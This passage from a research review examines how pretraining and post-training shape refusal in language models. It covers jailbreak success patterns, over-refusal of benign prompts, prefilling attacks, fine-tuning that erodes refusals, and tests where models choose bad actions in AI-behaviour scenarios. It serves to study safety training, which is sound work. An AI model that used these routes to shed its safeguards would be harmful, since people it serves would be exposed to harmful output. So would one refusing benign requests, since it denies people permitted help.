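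They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used WildGuard to find the share that were not refusals. They then correlated these shares between pairs of models, prompt by prompt. With only 20 samples per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so the team corrected for noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the measured correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ measure how consistently each model's own samples reproduce its pattern. For one typical pair, the correction raised the correlation from 0.771 to 0.813.

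The last column of the table covers the prompts that one model failed to refuse in at least 90% of attempts. It shows how many of them the other model also failed to refuse at least that often.

| What the two models share | Average correlation | Reliable failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same corpus, different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

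Starting from a different pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the corpus as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 corpora. Non-refusal rates on 50 random prompts were enough to match a model to the correct one of 75 pretraining runs 98 percent of the time.

The seed explains little of this. Graphics processors can add up numbers slightly differently each time, even when the initial weights and data order are the same. When the researchers repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, the weights diverged after one step. The resulting models correlated at 0.844 with one another and with models from the original run, much closer to 0.811 than to 0.984. Knowing the corpus and the seed would therefore not have been enough to predict exactly which jailbreaks would work.

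WildGuard made many mistakes on these prompts. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8 percent, but a correction based on human labels lowered that to 27.8 percent. Models from the same run give very similar responses, so a repeated mistake could make them look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. The gap between same-run and different-run pairs fell from 0.203 to 0.156.

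To test whether the pattern was specific to Tülu 3's safety examples, the team replaced them during SFT with the same number of examples from other public safety datasets, including BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. On the one corpus they tested, the gap was 0.178 with the new examples and 0.175 with the old ones.

The refusal direction accounts for part of the difference between runs. For each prompt, the researchers replaced a model's position along its own refusal direction in one middle layer with the value from a model of another run. Changing this single number per prompt closed about half of the gap in correlation.

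### How often a model refuses

The corpus accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates on the jailbreak prompts, the pretraining run for 32 percent, and the order of post-training examples for 19 percent.

These shares are rough estimates. The confidence interval for the corpus's share runs from 12 to 70 percent, and with a different judge the corpus accounted for 23 percent and the run for 49. The differences between corpora were modest, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Comparing one model from each of two corpora ranked the corpora in the wrong order 23 percent of the time.

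The pretraining run accounted for 72 percent of the variance in over-refusal, compared with 12 percent for the corpus. For example, Ai2 trained two base models on the same corpus, and each was then post-trained four times with the examples in a different order. One model refused 36 to 43 percent of benign prompts and the other 26 to 31 percent. A developer could easily mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a change in the safety data.

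### How the two findings fit together

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro measured how much refusal a model loses, which depended on the data it was trained on last. The correlations between the 150 models instead concern which prompts a model fails to refuse, and this depended mostly on chance events in pretraining.

A simple model can account for most of this. Suppose a model refuses prompt $i$ when

$$a_i + b > 0$$

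where $b$ is its general readiness to refuse and $a_i$ is how strongly that particular prompt triggers refusal. Raising $b$ produces more refusals without changing the order in which prompts get through. Safety text at the end of pretraining would then leave $b$ higher after DPO, which also explains the extra over-refusal in OLMo. A new pretraining run would change the values of $a_i$.

The model fits the over-refusal results for the 150 models less well. If the corpus mainly affected $b$, it should have changed refusals of harmful and benign prompts together, but the corpus explained little of the variation in refusals of benign prompts. Neither team tested this model.

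All 150 models had gone through DPO, so the differences between corpora may have arisen because some corpora help a model learn refusals during SFT or because they help it keep those refusals during DPO. Testing the same models after each stage would show which.

### Refusals placed in pretraining on purpose

Base models may pick up refusals by accident, for example from leaked assistant transcripts, but developers can also teach them deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* added refusal dialogues to the training text of 1.7-billion-parameter models. The researchers made these dialogues from the most harmful pages in a web corpus. In them, the assistant explains why it declines and sometimes suggests an alternative. The researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher, so that the refusals did not all come from a chatbot.

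After SFT that included safety examples, models with and without this pretraining both had attack success rates near zero. They differed only after the researchers fine-tuned them on grade-school math problems. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after that step. From the third row on, each row adds a kind of text to the one above.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after math training |
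|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages plus harmful ones rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons in the style of web articles added | 20.0% |

The refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points, though their effect might have been larger or smaller if the researchers had added them first. Over-refusal did not rise on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive topics.

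Removing harmful pages made the model less safe than leaving them in. One reason may be that a model that has never read about harm has trouble recognizing it. A model can also work out harmful answers from harmless facts. *Beyond Safe Data* demonstrated this with small models trained on text about an artificial world of drugs and their effects. The researchers removed every sentence that named a drug as a way to cause a harmful outcome, but kept sentences listing the drugs' side effects. After SFT, the model refused direct requests to cause harm, but it gave the harmful answer 30.6 percent of the time when the researchers supplied the start of its response.

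### When safety text has to come

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares models pretrained on 600 billion tokens, with the same kinds of safety text introduced at the beginning, after 20 percent of the run, after 60 percent, or not at all. With ordinary sampling, the models were usually safest when the safety text began after 20 or 60 percent. After fine-tuning on math, starting at 20 percent worked best. Models that received safety text early also complied slightly more often with ordinary harmless requests.

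This is consistent with the finding that safety text must come last, because in these models the safety text, once introduced, continued until the end of pretraining. Only the experiment on OLMo 2 tested what happens when ordinary text follows safety text. In the timing experiment, models that started receiving safety text earlier also received more of it in total, although the safest models were not always the ones that received the most.

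Early exposure helps other abilities last too. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed some of a model's later training data, such as text about music, into its pretraining. Models with and without this early exposure performed about equally on music after post-training, but those with it forgot less after further training on chemistry. When the researchers held the total amount of music text fixed, moving more of it into pretraining made the model worse at first but better after the chemistry training.

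Feng and colleagues suggest that a model develops more specialized features for skills it is exposed to early, and that later training is less likely to disturb those features. This could explain why refusals last longer after safety pretraining, but the researchers did not test refusal.

### How much further training the protection survives

Fine-tuning on math problems is a mild test of whether refusals survive. *Beyond Safe Data* instead fine-tuned the released *Safety Pretraining* model on harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose above 75 percent, both for that model and for one without safety pretraining.

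The written safety reflections from the same paper held up better. Each reflection briefly judges the passage before it as safe or unsafe, and the researchers added them to both the pretraining data and the SFT responses. A model trained this way had an attack success rate of 7 percent after fine-tuning on harmful examples. A model that had seen the reflections only in SFT quickly stopped producing them after the same fine-tuning, so including them in pretraining made the behavior more durable.

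But the 7 percent depended on mixing a few of the original SFT examples into the new data and prompting the model to begin each response with a judgment. A company can apply both safeguards only if it controls the fine-tuning and the way people use the model. Without them the rate was 79.5 percent, and even harmless fine-tuning raised it from 0 to 20.75 percent. Pretraining can slow the loss of safe behavior, but no experiment here made that behavior permanent in a model that others can retrain freely.

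### Text about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's behavior depends on how AI is portrayed in its pretraining text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. For one version, they added synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI behaves well in a high-stakes situation, which made up about 1 percent of the text. For another, they added a similar amount in which the AI behaves badly, and for a third, they removed most discussion of AI.

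The test described a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offered a good action and a bad one. The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. The rate was 31 percent for the model trained without discussion of AI, 51 percent for the one trained with the stories of bad behavior, and 9 percent for the one trained with the stories of good behavior. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so neither the ordinary model nor the one trained with the stories of bad behavior had a clear preference.

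Every model then went through the same SFT and DPO, with safety examples from the three datasets that Ai2 used for OLMo 3. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples still chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model pretrained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct a behavior more easily when the model has already learned to represent it clearly.

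Adding good examples only in the last 1 percent of training worked nearly as well as including them from the start. The rate after post-training was 15.2 percent with late exposure and 13.2 percent with exposure throughout. The late examples totaled 500 million tokens, about 0.09 percent of all the text, which is roughly the share at which the protection of refusal in OLMo 2 became uncertain. So little may have been enough here because the text matched the test more closely, as the researchers wrote thousands of documents around each test question.

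None of this measures refusal, since a model could choose the good action in such scenarios and still explain how to pick a lock for a burglary. The nearest equivalent in the OLMo 2 experiment is the copy trained on writing about AI behavior, which kept its refusals about as poorly as the web-text copy. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much chance contributed to their results.

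### What remains of the case for SFT

The OLMo 2 experiment supports the view that SFT makes refusal reliable. The same SFT examples brought the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts to between 87 and 90 percent, whether it had first been trained on extra web text, safety text or no extra text. The researchers did not report refusal rates before SFT, so the base checkpoint may already have had some tendency to refuse. Still, if pretraining were the main source of refusals, adding safety text should have raised the rate after SFT, and it did not.

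Refusal comes from SFT in the sense that it becomes reliable there, but pretraining influences what it covers and how long it lasts. Two models with different pretraining can learn from identical refusals and then fail on different jailbreaks, or lose very different amounts of refusal after the same DPO training. Measuring the refusal rate right after SFT would not reveal either difference.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models. The two main experiments used models of about 1 billion parameters, and the largest model in any of these studies had 6.9 billion. With 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, 500 million tokens of safety text no longer protected refusal. But developers often finish pretraining with much more selected text. OLMo 3's midtraining, for example, used 200 times as many tokens, so its effect on later refusals could be larger. Ai2 could test this by repeating midtraining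 without the Tülu 3 examples, applying the same post-training, and comparing refusal and over-refusal after each stage.
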